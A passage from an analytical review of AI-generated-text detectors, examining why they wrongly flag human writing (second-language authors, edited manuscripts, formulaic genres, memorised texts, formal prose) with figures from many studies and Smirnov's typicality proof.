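That conclusion is sound for perplexity under Llama, but typicality in a broader sense could still matter, as it did for Smirnov's open-source classifier. Al Ali and colleagues did not measure typicality inside their detectors. Also, when a detector scores nearly all human texts close to zero, the scores vary so little that any correlation would be hard to detect. The second premise is therefore doubtful for newer trained detectors if it means perplexity, and unsettled if it means typicality.

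### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park and colleagues avoided mismatched groups by comparing each document with an edited version of itself. They obtained 135,389 texts by L2 writers from Wordvice, an English editing company, along with the versions its native-speaking editors produced between 2018 and 2025. About half were academic papers, and more than a third were admission essays. The company's rules allowed editors to use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite or paraphrase. A typical edit added or deleted characters equal to about 17.5% of the original length.

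The study tested 13 detectors on the texts. The table shows some of the false positive rates, before and after editing, for documents from before 2023, which were assumed to contain no modern AI text.

| Detector | Type | Original (%) | Edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Absolute score | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Normalised score | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9 | 27.3 |
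| Binoculars | Normalised score | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1 | 93.9 |

The same human edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a document and MAGE less likely to. Editing an L2 writer's manuscript to sound more native would therefore lower the risk of a flag from MAGE but slightly raise it from Fast-DetectGPT. Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts in score. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the fifth of documents with the lightest edits and by 0.21 in the fifth with the heaviest.

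After editing, the scores based on token statistics moved towards AI, which fits the Czech study's account of vocabulary and errors. Editors correct mistakes, which makes the text more predictable. In Liang's experiment, ChatGPT made the text less predictable by replacing common words with less expected ones. Both changes bring L2 prose closer to what a reader might expect of a native speaker, but they have opposite effects on perplexity.

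The study has no native authors for comparison, so its results concern the effect of editing rather than a gap between L2 and native writers. Professional editing also produces more polished prose than most native speakers write. The extent of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, and the changes were large enough to matter, by the researchers' standard, in only seven of the 13 detectors.

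The absolute rates depend on the cut-off, so they need particular caution. Park and colleagues converted each detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. A different cut-off would also have changed the effect of editing on the number of flags, since a detector that already flags every original cannot flag more of the edited versions. The paper's fuller results give different rates for two of the classifiers in the same period, falling from 21.9% to 8.9% for MAGE and from 75.8% to 70.1% for RADAR. The direction of change is the same in both sets of results, but the levels are uncertain. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited prose.

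### Detectors trained for the task

If predictable writing doesn't have to be flagged more often, a detector trained on enough L2 writing should be able to avoid the bias. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants, has tried to build one. In 2024 Yang Jiang, Jiangang Hao, Michael Fauss and Chen Li published a study of detectors for GRE essays, with separate results for native and non-native speakers of English. On the ETS website, Jiang puts the detectors' accuracy at close to 100 percent. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) cites the study as evidence, from a large dataset, that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native speakers.

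An exam gives a detector several advantages. Hao points out that the questions are known in advance, everyone has the same time, and supervised candidates supply many essays known to be human-written. Developers can therefore estimate the human side of the likelihood ratio from writers like the candidates, including L2 writers. Smirnov's finding that L2 English is separable from AI text also suggests that such a detector could work for L2 candidates.

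This approach can also use perplexity. In experiments for the 2026 chapter, Hao trained detectors only on features derived from GPT-2 perplexity, such as the perplexity of the whole essay and the range across its sentences. A trained detector can learn to treat low perplexity differently depending on the other features, whereas a fixed cut-off treats all low scores alike. Each detector did well on essays from the AI model it was trained on. Most detectors trained on earlier GPT models struggled with essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini, but one trained on essays from all the models did well on every model's essays.

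Hao did not report separate false positive rates for L2 writers in those experiments. Developers have to keep retraining their detectors on new AI models, so a fairness result from 2024 does not show that a later version is fair. Hao also wrote the 2024 study with Jiang and works for ETS, which has an interest in showing that detection can be fair. Hao warns in the chapter that other detectors may have unequal error rates for L2 writers.

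The GRE result shows that detectors need not be biased against L2 writers. It does not show that a product sold to universities is fair, because universities receive essays on any subject, of any length, from students the developers may never have sampled. The 2023 results and the near-universal flagging of the Wordvice texts are good reasons not to use absolute scores with a fixed cut-off on L2 writing at all.

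### Proficiency

L2 writers vary widely in their command of the language, and their risk of being flagged probably differs too. In the Czech study, average surprisal was 3.48 for the main L2 group and 2.97 for the advanced one. The word-frequency detector flagged 8.7% of the main group and 24.1% of the advanced group, while RobeCzech flagged 32.6% and 75.9%. Both detectors also flagged older native students more often than younger ones, so more accomplished writing was riskier for both native and L2 writers. Plagramme showed no such increase, so this pattern too depends on the detector.

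Li and Wan studied proficiency on a larger scale, using two short essays from each of 2,569 people in an Asian corpus of learner English. Everyone wrote about the same subjects, a smoking ban in restaurants and part-time jobs, which removes one of the mismatches in the 2023 comparison. The learners ranged from elementary to upper-intermediate level. The AI essays were generated by twelve language models prompted to imitate writers with particular backgrounds.

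For nearly all of the nine detectors, accuracy varied with the writer's proficiency and with whether English was a native, second or foreign language in the writer's environment, after controlling for gender and field of study. However, accuracy combines false flags on human essays with missed AI essays. A detector might be less accurate at one proficiency level because it wrongly flags more essays by real learners or because it misses more AI text that imitates them, and only the false flags harm honest writers.

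The corpus also contains just 73 native speakers, under 3% of the total, so it is much better for comparing learners at different levels than for comparing learners with native speakers. To find out which learners are most likely to be wrongly flagged, a researcher would need a detector's false positive rate at each level, with the same cut-off throughout.

### Language

Plagramme's results come closest to a comparison across languages, because the same product processed both the Czech and the English essays. It flagged 2% of the main group of Czech L2 essays and none of the 29 advanced ones, but 23.1% of the English TOEFL essays. Newer technology cannot explain that difference. It might come from the language, the exam setting of the English essays, or the kind of English text that Plagramme's developers used for training.

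Russian speakers wrote 27% of the main Czech L2 set and Chinese speakers 16%. In the advanced set, Russian speakers wrote 59%, and most of the other writers also spoke a Slavic language, so most of these writers were learning a language closely related to their own. Their vocabulary and mistakes may differ from those of a Chinese speaker writing English. Results for one pairing of first and second language are therefore a poor guide to another, and a university that teaches in a language other than English cannot rely on English tests to show whether a detector is biased.

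### Text length

Turnitin responded to Liang's study by testing its own detector. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin has an interest in this outcome, and the lack of a significant difference for longer texts could also mean that the sample was too small to detect a modest gap.

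The effect of length is plausible, however. Hao notes that detectors are much less accurate on short answers, which give them less evidence. Simple statistics show how this loss of accuracy can affect L2 writers more when a detector uses average surprisal.

Suppose a detector flags any text whose average surprisal is below 2.0. Over the long run, a native writer's prose averages 3.0 and a second-language writer's averages 2.7, both with a standard deviation of 3 across individual tokens. If tokens varied independently, the average of a 100-token text would have a standard deviation of 3/√100, or 0.3. The detector would flag about 0.04% of the native writer's texts and 1% of the second-language writer's. For 400-token texts, the standard deviation would halve to 0.15, and the detector would flag almost nothing by either writer.

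Extra length helps here because both writers' long-run averages are above the cut-off. For an L2 writer with an average of 1.9, it would raise the flag rate from 63% at 100 tokens to 75% at 400. A minimum length can therefore narrow the average gap between L2 and native writers while the detector still flags most of what some L2 writers produce.

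## Formulaic genres and famous texts

Human prose can also have lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to the writer's command of the language. The genre may supply much of the wording, as in a recipe or a legal clause, or limit the vocabulary, as in a technical manual. The model may also have memorised the text in training, as with the US Constitution, though this rarely affects someone who is writing something new.

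### Convention

Writers of abstracts, methods sections, legal clauses, job letters and recipes reuse phrases that their readers expect. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes a theory that people retrieve stored chunks of language, some of them several words long, instead of picking each word separately, and that frequent use makes a chunk more automatic. On this theory, a scientist who has written "these results suggest that" fifty times produces it as one unit. A language model trained on scientific papers assigns high probability to the later words of the phrase, so they add little surprisal.

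Conventional texts still have room for new content. In an invented 100-token abstract, 40 tokens belong to stock phrases and have a surprisal of 0.2 nats each, while the other 60 report the findings, at 4.0 nats each. The average is 2.48 nats, a perplexity of about 12. If every token had a surprisal of 4.0 nats, the perplexity would be about 55.

Human writing is more predictable in some genres than in others. In *RAID* (2024), Dugan, Hwang and colleagues took about 15,000 human texts in eight genres and searched for the cut-off at which each detector would flag 5% of the human texts in each genre. They set one detector, GLTR, to measure the share of a text's tokens that were among its language model's ten most likely predictions. Its cut-off was 0.863 for recipes, 0.767 for Reddit posts and 0.726 for scientific abstracts, the lowest of the eight genres. The figure for abstracts may be low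 because GLTR uses a small GPT-2 model, which probably assigns low probability to technical terms. In the Czech study, by contrast, thesis abstracts were the most predictable human genre under a newer model.

It is hard to tell why a standard contract clause has low perplexity. The clause follows the conventions of its genre, but lawyers also copy it word for word, so a model may have memorised it. Rewording the clause without changing its legal meaning should help to separate the two causes. Perplexity should rise sharply if memorisation was the cause, but stay fairly low if convention was, because the model has also learned the genre's other stock phrases.

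### Restricted vocabulary

Some maintenance manuals follow a controlled language, a set of rules that permits only approved words. Such rules don't automatically lower perplexity. If a model splits its probability equally among eight words at some point in a sentence, each has a surprisal of 2.08. The writer's choice still has that surprisal when the rules permit only two of the eight, because the model's probabilities don't reflect the rules. The surprisal falls towards 0.69, the figure for two equally likely words, only if the model learns the restriction from earlier sentences or from similar manuals in its training data. Perplexity also falls if the model already assigns high probability to the approved words.

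Chemistry abstracts are hard to fit to this explanation because their vocabulary is narrow but full of rare terms and numbers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of abstracts in four fields with their scores from Pangram and GPTZero. Scores rose with the share of long words and of words from the Academic Word List, which contains 570 word families common across scholarly subjects (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35). They fell slightly with the frequency of numbers and symbols (−0.15 to −0.20). General academic vocabulary may therefore be riskier than specialist terms. However, the team pooled human abstracts with AI rewrites, so the correlations may partly reflect words that AI uses more often.

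### The US Constitution and other memorised texts

A model that has seen a passage many times in training can predict it almost word for word. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* reports a test on 11 famous texts, of which the detector flagged three as AI-written. It flags any text that it scores below about 0.90. The table shows six of the 11 texts, with perplexities calculated from the logarithms in the paper.

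| Text | Perplexity | Binoculars score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 2.0 | 0.76 | AI |
| "I have a dream" speech | 2.7 | 0.81 | AI |
| Extract from the *Cosmos* series | 10.9 | 0.85 | AI |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 3.1 | 0.92 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 15.2 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 27.0 | 1.01 | Human |

The two songs help to separate memorisation from style. Bob Dylan wrote both, but "To Fall in Love with You" is unreleased, and its perplexity is about nine times that of the other song. The Dickens chapter shows that a model may not have memorised a book even if it is famous.

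Comparing actual with expected surprisal, as Binoculars does, doesn't fully correct for memorisation. In a memorised passage, a model might give the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. The correct word then has a surprisal of 0.11, while the expected surprisal is 0.56 (using one model for both, for simplicity). The ratio is 0.19, far into the range classified as AI-written. A memorised passage can consist almost entirely of words this predictable. An ordinary abstract has them only in its stock phrases, and its less predictable words contribute much more to both totals.

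The paper argues that these flags are consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is whether a similar model could plausibly have generated the text. A model that has memorised the Constitution could plausibly generate it. Such a flag might be useful in a plagiarism check but harmful to someone removing AI text from a training set.

Critics of detectors also cite flagged passages of scripture. None of the 11 texts was scripture, but the same explanation probably applies, because well-known verses appear in many editions, sermons and web pages.

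These cases prove that a detector can flag text that no AI wrote. They are weak evidence of how often it flags ordinary writers, because a student's new essay was not in the model's training data. A company could also add the Constitution to a list of exceptions without helping any student. Memorisation can affect new work mainly through quotations. If a fifth of a law essay quotes the Constitution and the rest has an average surprisal of 3.0, the quotations lower the essay's perplexity from 20 to about 13. An examiner should therefore remove quotations before running a perplexity-based detector.

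### False positive rates by genre

Abstracts published before ChatGPT provide the clearest recent evidence, since almost any flag on them is a false positive. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) sent Pangram 5,000 abstracts from the journal *PNAS*. Karr and colleagues tested 306 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The table compares their results with those for ZeroGPT, a commercial detector in the RAID study.

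| Human text | Detector | Cut-off | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PNAS* abstracts, 2009–2018 | Pangram 3.3.2 | Default verdict | 0.02% |
| Abstracts in four fields, 2013–2015 | Pangram 3.2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Abstracts in four fields, 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 0.5 | 0% |
| Recipes | ZeroGPT | 1.0 | 52% |
| Wikipedia introductions | ZeroGPT | 1.0 | 48% |
| BBC news | ZeroGPT | 1.0 | 29% |
| Film reviews | ZeroGPT | 1.0 | 5% |
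| Book summaries | ZeroGPT | 0.25 | 9% |
| Poems | ZeroGPT | 0.125 | 5% |
| Abstracts, 2023 or later | ZeroGPT | 0.5 | 4% |
| Reddit posts | ZeroGPT | 0.375 | 1% |

Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 *PNAS* abstracts, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate has an upper limit of 0.11%. The sample of 306 is less informative because a true rate of about 1% could still produce no flags. Both sets have been public for years, so the companies may have trained their detectors on some of these abstracts. Even so, the results contradict the idea that every detector over-flags scientific abstracts. Results depend heavily on the tool, as GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose model that Karr and colleagues used for comparison, flagged 46.7% of the same 306 abstracts.

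Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows which of these authors used AI, but unless theology's style has changed, greater use of AI in the field is a more likely explanation for the gap than its conventions. If those conventions caused the flags, Pangram should also have flagged some of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it flagged none.

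ZeroGPT's high false positive rates for recipes, Wikipedia and news are consistent with an effect of conventional writing, but memorisation could also contribute, since websites copy such texts widely. Dugan and colleagues limited their abstracts to those from 2023 onwards to rule out memorisation, but some of those may contain AI text. The genre figures are incompatible with the paper's overall false positive rate for ZeroGPT of 0.90% at a cut-off of 0.95, but consistent with its statement that the rate never fell below 16.9%.

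Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, report higher false-positive rates for open methods. On 1,000 human-written passages from scientific papers, the rate was 8.9% for a RoBERTa classifier and 9.8% for a detector similar to DetectGPT. After reading some of the passages, the researchers concluded that RoBERTa over-flagged structured, low-perplexity phrasing. This is weak evidence, because they didn't test that explanation separately and their paper misdescribes at least one work it cites.

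False positives are harder to measure in peer reviews. *Gen-Review* (2025) describes a test of Binoculars at a cut-off of about 0.85, which should give a false positive rate of 1%. The detector caught all the AI-written reviews and also flagged some that people had submitted to the ICLR conference. These flags don't give a false positive rate, because some reviewers may have used AI.

*Beyond Rating* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated reviews, treats a low Binoculars score as a sign of formulaic language and little intellectual depth. The US Constitution has a low score of 0.76, so a low score is not reliable evidence that a text lacks depth.

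The evidence for medical and legal prose is thinner. Detectors rarely flagged the original letters in the dermatology study, but those letters are only one kind of medical writing. The Constitution is a poor guide to legal drafting because its low perplexity comes from memorisation.

### Would a threshold for each genre solve the problem?

Defenders of detection can reply that a genre effect is only a calibration error. If a detector flags too many recipes, its operator can raise the cut-off for recipes. The RAID results partly support this. With a separate cut-off for each genre, 11 of the 12 detectors came within about one percentage point of the 5% target. ZeroGPT was the exception, because it gave so many human texts the maximum score that no cut-off could bring it close to the target.

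The table shows how much AI text three detectors still caught at those cut-offs. The RoBERTa classifier had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

| Genre | GLTR | RoBERTa | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 62.0% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| News | 66.9% | 45.1% | 80.7% |
| Recipes | 67.2% | 5.9% | 76.6% |
| Poetry | 34.8% | 32.0% | 81.0% |

Calibration worked well for Binoculars, which caught a similar share of AI text in every genre. It made RoBERTa useless for recipes. At a false positive rate of 5%, RoBERTa caught only 5% of the AI-written recipes, the same share that flagging recipes at random would catch.

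Newer AI models weaken the case even for Binoculars. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite *PNAS* abstracts. They set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of human abstracts. Across the 23 models, Binoculars caught a median of 2.5% of the rewrites and Fast-DetectGPT 4.3%. Both detectors also performed poorly when measured across all cut-offs, with median AUROCs of 0.67 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT. Rewrites keep much of the original content, so they are probably harder to detect than abstracts an AI writes from scratch.

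AI text can be detected even in a formulaic genre. Nakajima and Mizuno trained RoBERTa classifiers on *PNAS* abstracts and AI rewrites of them. When the rewrites came from the model that the classifier had to detect, the median detection rate was 99.9% at the same false positive rate. Classifiers trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models caught 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno also combined 23 classifiers, one for each AI model, and flagged an abstract if any classifier did. Although each had a false positive rate of 1%, together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Calibrating the classifiers as a set reduced this to 1.1%, but the set then missed about one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

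Genre-specific thresholds can therefore control the average false positive rate if the operator knows the genre and has enough human examples of it, but they can't add information that the score lacks. An average rate of 5% across all recipes also doesn't protect the cooks who follow the template most closely, because their recipes are the most likely to be flagged.

### Who writes in these genres

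Scientists write abstracts and methods sections throughout their careers, often in a second language, and a detector's result can decide whether their papers are reviewed. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, a leading computer science conference screened one of its tracks with a commercial detector in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. That figure doesn't show how many rejections were mistaken.

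Junior professionals who draft contracts, clinical notes or routine reports may have less freedom than senior colleagues to depart from a template. Students often learn a fixed essay plan and a list of linking phrases, and job applicants copy model letters. Habits from one genre may carry over to another. Li and Wan found that a student's academic field affected the accuracy of some detectors, even though all the students wrote about the same two subjects.

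These writers can't always protect themselves by making their prose less predictable. A student may lose marks for abandoning the required structure, and a trainee lawyer who rewords a standard clause may change its legal effect.

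## Formal, fluent prose and the argument that its misjudgement cannot be removed

Even without a template, fluent, correct prose by educated native speakers resembles much of what language models learned from, and Smirnov argues that trained detectors will keep flagging it. On this account, detectors recognise text from new AI models mainly by its typicality, which formal human prose shares, so a detector that did not use typicality would stop flagging formal writers but would also miss text from the new models.

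Smirnov supports the argument with experiments on open-source detectors and with a mathematical proof. The proof covers less than the experiments do, and some commercial detectors now flag very little formal human writing.

### Human essays that outscore AI text

Smirnov's main detector is built on ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, and trained on HC3, a collection of ChatGPT answers and mostly informal human answers to the same questions. It gives the median formal essay by a native speaker an AI score of 99.5%. AI text generated at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, scores only 10.5%. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags 33.5% of *New York Times* articles as AI-written.

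Smirnov traces these scores to ELECTRA's state before anyone trained it to detect AI. The unmodified model turns each text into a vector, h. Subtracting the average vector of the informal human answers from the average vector of the AI texts gives a direction, d. A text's position along that direction is its typicality score:

s = h · d

Before training, newspaper articles had a higher s than informal human answers in 81% of pairs with ELECTRA, 94% with RoBERTa and 83% with DeBERTa, another model of the same kind. After training, the figures were 89%, 89% and 97%. Formal human prose therefore fell on the AI side before the models were trained on any labels, and training changed this fairly little.

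The direction also predicts authorship poorly. On the EvoBench benchmark, AI texts had a higher s than human texts in only 30% to 34% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. This is good evidence that s measures how typical a text is, and that AI authorship raises it only in some collections.

### What training adds

To find out what a detector learns from its labels, Smirnov predicted the trained detector's score from the vectors of the unmodified model. The part of the score that this prediction captures is inherited, and the residual comes from training. Smirnov then tested each part on text from an AI model that the detector had not trained on. The table gives the AUROCs for Chinese prose and Python code.

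| Material | Inherited part | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese prose | 0.825 | 0.648 |
| Python code | 0.994 | 0.73 |

The residual is useful on AI models from the training set, where a detector that ignores typicality can separate AI text from formal essays with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.97. The residual also helps identify which of eleven models wrote a text, with about 26% accuracy compared with 9% for guessing. Smirnov concludes that it consists largely of the habits of particular models, which don't help detect a new model with different habits.

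Training still matters on unfamiliar text. The whole Chinese detector scored 0.869, higher than the inherited part alone. In English, a simple classifier using the unmodified model's vectors scored 0.752 on text from new AI models, while a fully trained detector scored 0.831.

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) also reports this loss of accuracy. Trained detectors were near-perfect on familiar material but did much worse with new prompts, AI models or datasets. This supports the claim that much of what detectors learn fails to transfer, but not the claim that the part that does transfer is typicality.

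### The three propositions

Smirnov's proof uses a cut-off θ on the typicality score s. Let F(θ) be the share of formal human texts with s at or above θ, I(θ) the same share for informal human texts, and G(θ) the share for AI texts. The proof has four premises:

1. One dimension: for human text, the detector's score depends only on s and never falls as s rises.
2. Ordering: F(θ) is greater than I(θ) at every cut-off in practical use.
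3. Overlap: AI text and formal human text have similar values of s. Their difference is δ, the largest gap that any rule based on s could produce between the shares of the two that it flags.
4. Other information: something besides s separates AI text from formal human text, at least for AI models in the training data.

The first proposition is about recalibration, which means rescaling the scores or moving the cut-off without regard to who wrote the text. If a detector that uses only s must catch a share t of AI text, then G(θ) = t determines θ, and θ determines both groups' false positive rates. Recalibration can trade false positives against missed AI text, but it can't make the two rates equal unless the detector flags texts at random.

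The second sets a minimum for over-flagging:

F(θ) ≥ t − δ

The third extends this to every rule based on s, however complicated:

true positive rate − false positive rate for formal text ≤ δ

A detector can beat that limit only by using information other than s.

Suppose that s follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, with averages of 2.0 for AI text, 1.5 for formal human text and −1.0 for informal human text. Catching 90% of AI text requires a cut-off of 0.72, which flags 78% of formal texts and 4% of informal ones. Here δ is 0.20, so the guaranteed minimum flagging rate for formal texts is 70%. If the operator settles for catching half the AI text, the rates fall to 31% for formal texts and 0.1% for informal ones.

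The recalibration result holds for any detector that produces a single score, whatever the score measures, because fixing the share of AI text the detector catches fixes the cut-off and therefore every group's false positive rate. The premises about typicality matter for the direction of the gap and for the minimum.

The broadest version of the claim is that any training method that removes a detector's dependence on typicality must make it worse at detecting text from new AI models. Smirnov also concedes that this "is not a theorem". Smirnov's own tool is a counterexample, since it subtracts the typicality direction from a finished detector without reducing its ability to separate AI from human text, but it doesn't remove the over-flagging. The case for an unavoidable trade-off therefore depends on the experiments.

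### Comparison with the fairness theorems

Smirnov compares the proof with the impossibility theorems that Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2017. They studied risk scores, such as predictions of reoffending. Chouldechova's result follows from an identity that applies equally to detectors:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

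Here p is the share of a group's texts that an AI wrote, and v is the share of flags on that group that are correct. Suppose AI wrote half of one group's essays and a fifth of another's. If the detector catches 80% of AI essays in each group, and 90% of its flags in each group are correct, the false positive rates have to be 8.9% and 2.2%. Unless a detector is perfect, it can't equalise all three rates when the groups use AI to different extents.

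Smirnov's argument doesn't require any difference in AI use. It applies when the detector's score itself measures how a group writes. Smirnov's limit holds only while a detector relies on typicality, so it is easier to avoid than the 2017 identity, which holds for every detector.

### Six attempts to remove the over-flagging

Smirnov tried six kinds of technical fix. The table shows typical results, which come from different base models, test sets and cut-offs, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

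| Method | Formal human text flagged | Detection of new AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract typicality from a finished detector | 5.5% to 4.7% | Unchanged |
| Erase typicality mathematically (LEACE) | Up 10.7 points | Unchanged |
| Train for consistent results across AI models | 4.6% to 4.0% | Unchanged on ELECTRA, collapsed on RoBERTa |
| Penalise correlation with typicality | 40% to 98% | AUROC from 0.89 to 0.04 |
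| Train against an adversary that looks for typicality | 21% to 32% | AUROC from 0.76 to 0.16 |
| Remove the typicality direction during training | 0.2% to 2.5% | Unchanged |

Four of the six attempted fixes increased the over-flagging. Smirnov's explanation for the penalty's result is that it weakens the link between typicality and score within each group of texts, while over-flagging is a difference between groups. Combining eight detectors also failed, flagging 19.8% of formal texts, compared with 7.6% for the best single detector.

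Smirnov also compared 56 deployed detectors and found that those better at detecting text from unseen AI models were generally less fair to formal writers (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation is strong, but open-source detectors often share base models and training data, so the 56 are not independent tests.

In a harder test, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of formal human text from an unfamiliar collection to catch 90% of text from new AI models. That rate was 13% when the human and AI texts came from the same domain.

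### Native writers, second-language writers and dialect speakers

According to Smirnov, the harm falls on formal prose by native speakers and hardly at all on second-language or dialect writing. The table gives the ELECTRA detector's false positive rates at a cut-off that catches 90% of AI text.

| Human text | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Formal essays by native speakers | 8.0% |
| Academic prose | 7.1% |
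| *New York Times* articles | 0.8% |
| Reddit answers | 0.5% |
| L2 exam essays | about 0.1% |
| African American English | about 0.1% |
| Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) | about 0.1% |

This result is compatible with the 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which detectors flagged most of the TOEFL essays, because the two samples of L2 writing differ in perplexity. The TOEFL essays had low perplexity. Smirnov's L2 essays come from an upper-intermediate Cambridge exam, and their average surprisal under GPT-2 was a standard deviation higher than that of the informal native answers. Both results fit the idea that detectors flag typical prose, but neither sample represents all L2 writers.

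Calling the people at risk "native" writers is also misleading, because detectors process only the text and many L2 writers produce formal academic prose. In the Wordvice study, several open-source detectors flagged nearly all of the L2 manuscripts.

The low rates for L2 and dialect text also depend on the cut-off. The same detector flagged 46.5% of the Hinglish texts at its default setting. When Smirnov trained classifiers with fairness in mind and required them to catch 90% of text from new AI models, the ELECTRA version still flagged 46% of the L2 exam essays, while the RoBERTa and DeBERTa versions flagged at most 13%. The African American English sample is transcribed speech, so it is weak evidence about essays by the same speakers.

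### How well the premises hold

The one-dimension premise fits familiar text well, where a single direction reproduces at least 99% of a detector's AUROC. On unfamiliar text, detectors use between three and ten directions. The proof is therefore best supported where over-flagging is mild. The 69% figure is an experimental result from conditions in which the premise is doubtful, and the proof doesn't explain it.

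The premise also fails for a larger detector that Smirnov built from the eight-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3-8B. At its default cut-off, the detector flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles as AI-written. Moving the cut-off reduced this to 16%, while the detector still caught 90% of AI text.

The overlap between formal human text and AI text varies with the base model. At the same detection rate, ELECTRA flagged 5.6% of formal essays, DeBERTa 17.6% and RoBERTa 43.6%. In another comparison, Smirnov set eight detectors to flag 5% of informal human text. The four strongest then flagged 71% to 98% of the formal essays, and the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

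Which group gets more false positives depends on the training data. When Smirnov swapped which kind of human text was more typical in that data, the false positives moved from formal to informal writing on all ten base models tested. HC3 contains few examples of formal prose by humans, so a detector trained on it gets little evidence that people write that way too.

Smirnov accepts that there are two ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Normalised scores, which compare a text's predictability with an expected level, largely avoid over-flagging formal prose. But Binoculars, which uses such a score, caught only 15.9% of text from new AI models, compared with 96.6% for a trained detector at the same false positive rate.

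The other way is to train the detector on formal writing labelled as human. In the hardest test, this reduced the false positive rate for formal essays from 68% to 42%. Adding L2 essays but no formal ones raised that rate to 72%. One aggressive method lowered it to 14% but raised the rate for L2 essays to 80%. Smirnov therefore warns that developers need labelled examples from every group of writers the detector will judge.

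Nakajima and Mizuno's test is more hopeful because they trained their RoBERTa classifiers on human-written *PNAS* abstracts. The classifiers failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, but on the 18 other model versions newer than the training data, they caught at least 85% of each version's rewrites, with a median of 95.4%, while flagging about 1% of human abstracts.

These classifiers usually worked on new models too, without many false positives on formal prose. They transferred worst between models with the most different vocabularies, which suggests that they relied on words that many models use often. However, the experiment covered only one journal, and Smirnov's claim is about new AI models and new collections of human text at the same time.

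### Pangram's training on human text

Pangram has gone much further than Smirnov's experiments in using labelled human text. Emi and Spero describe a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 15 million reviews, 7 million books and 3 million scientific papers. The date serves as the label because little AI text was in circulation then. The burden Smirnov describes is therefore light for published genres but heavier for private writing. The pool had only 23,000 pieces of student work.

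Adding more data stopped improving accuracy at about 40,000 examples per domain. Accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million examples in total, because most texts were too easy for the classifier to learn anything from. The company then added up to 10,000 of the classifier's own false positives from each domain, each with an AI-written counterpart. For a student essay, for example, the developers asked an AI for a suitable title and then for an essay of the same length under that title. The table shows false positive rates on human texts kept out of training.

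| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| L2 English | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing | 0.75% | 0.04% |

False positive rates fell in every domain, including student writing, for which the company had too few texts to search for false positives. Email is a better test of Smirnov's warning, because Pangram excluded it from training. The false positive rate for email fell from 6.6% to either 0.8% or zero, as the company gives two conflicting figures. Protecting some kinds of writer evidently didn't shift the errors to email.

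Pangram also reported flagging none of Liang's 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school-age learners of English and 0.09% of 5,600 texts by students in Asia. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites an overall false positive rate of 0.04% for Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026.

The proof allows a detector to avoid this misjudgement by using information other than typicality, so these results do not refute it. They do count against the practical claim that trained detectors will always over-flag, but a company's tests of its own product need outside confirmation.

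### The Chicago audit

The best-known outside test is in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. They then ran three commercial detectors and an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. For each detector and genre, they chose the cut-off that maximized the gap between true and false positive rates. The table gives the percentage of human passages flagged.

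| Genre | Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 300 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 77.8 |
| Résumés | 192 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.1 |
| Blogs | 200 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 64.9 |
| Novels | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 53.2 |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 51.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 30.6 |

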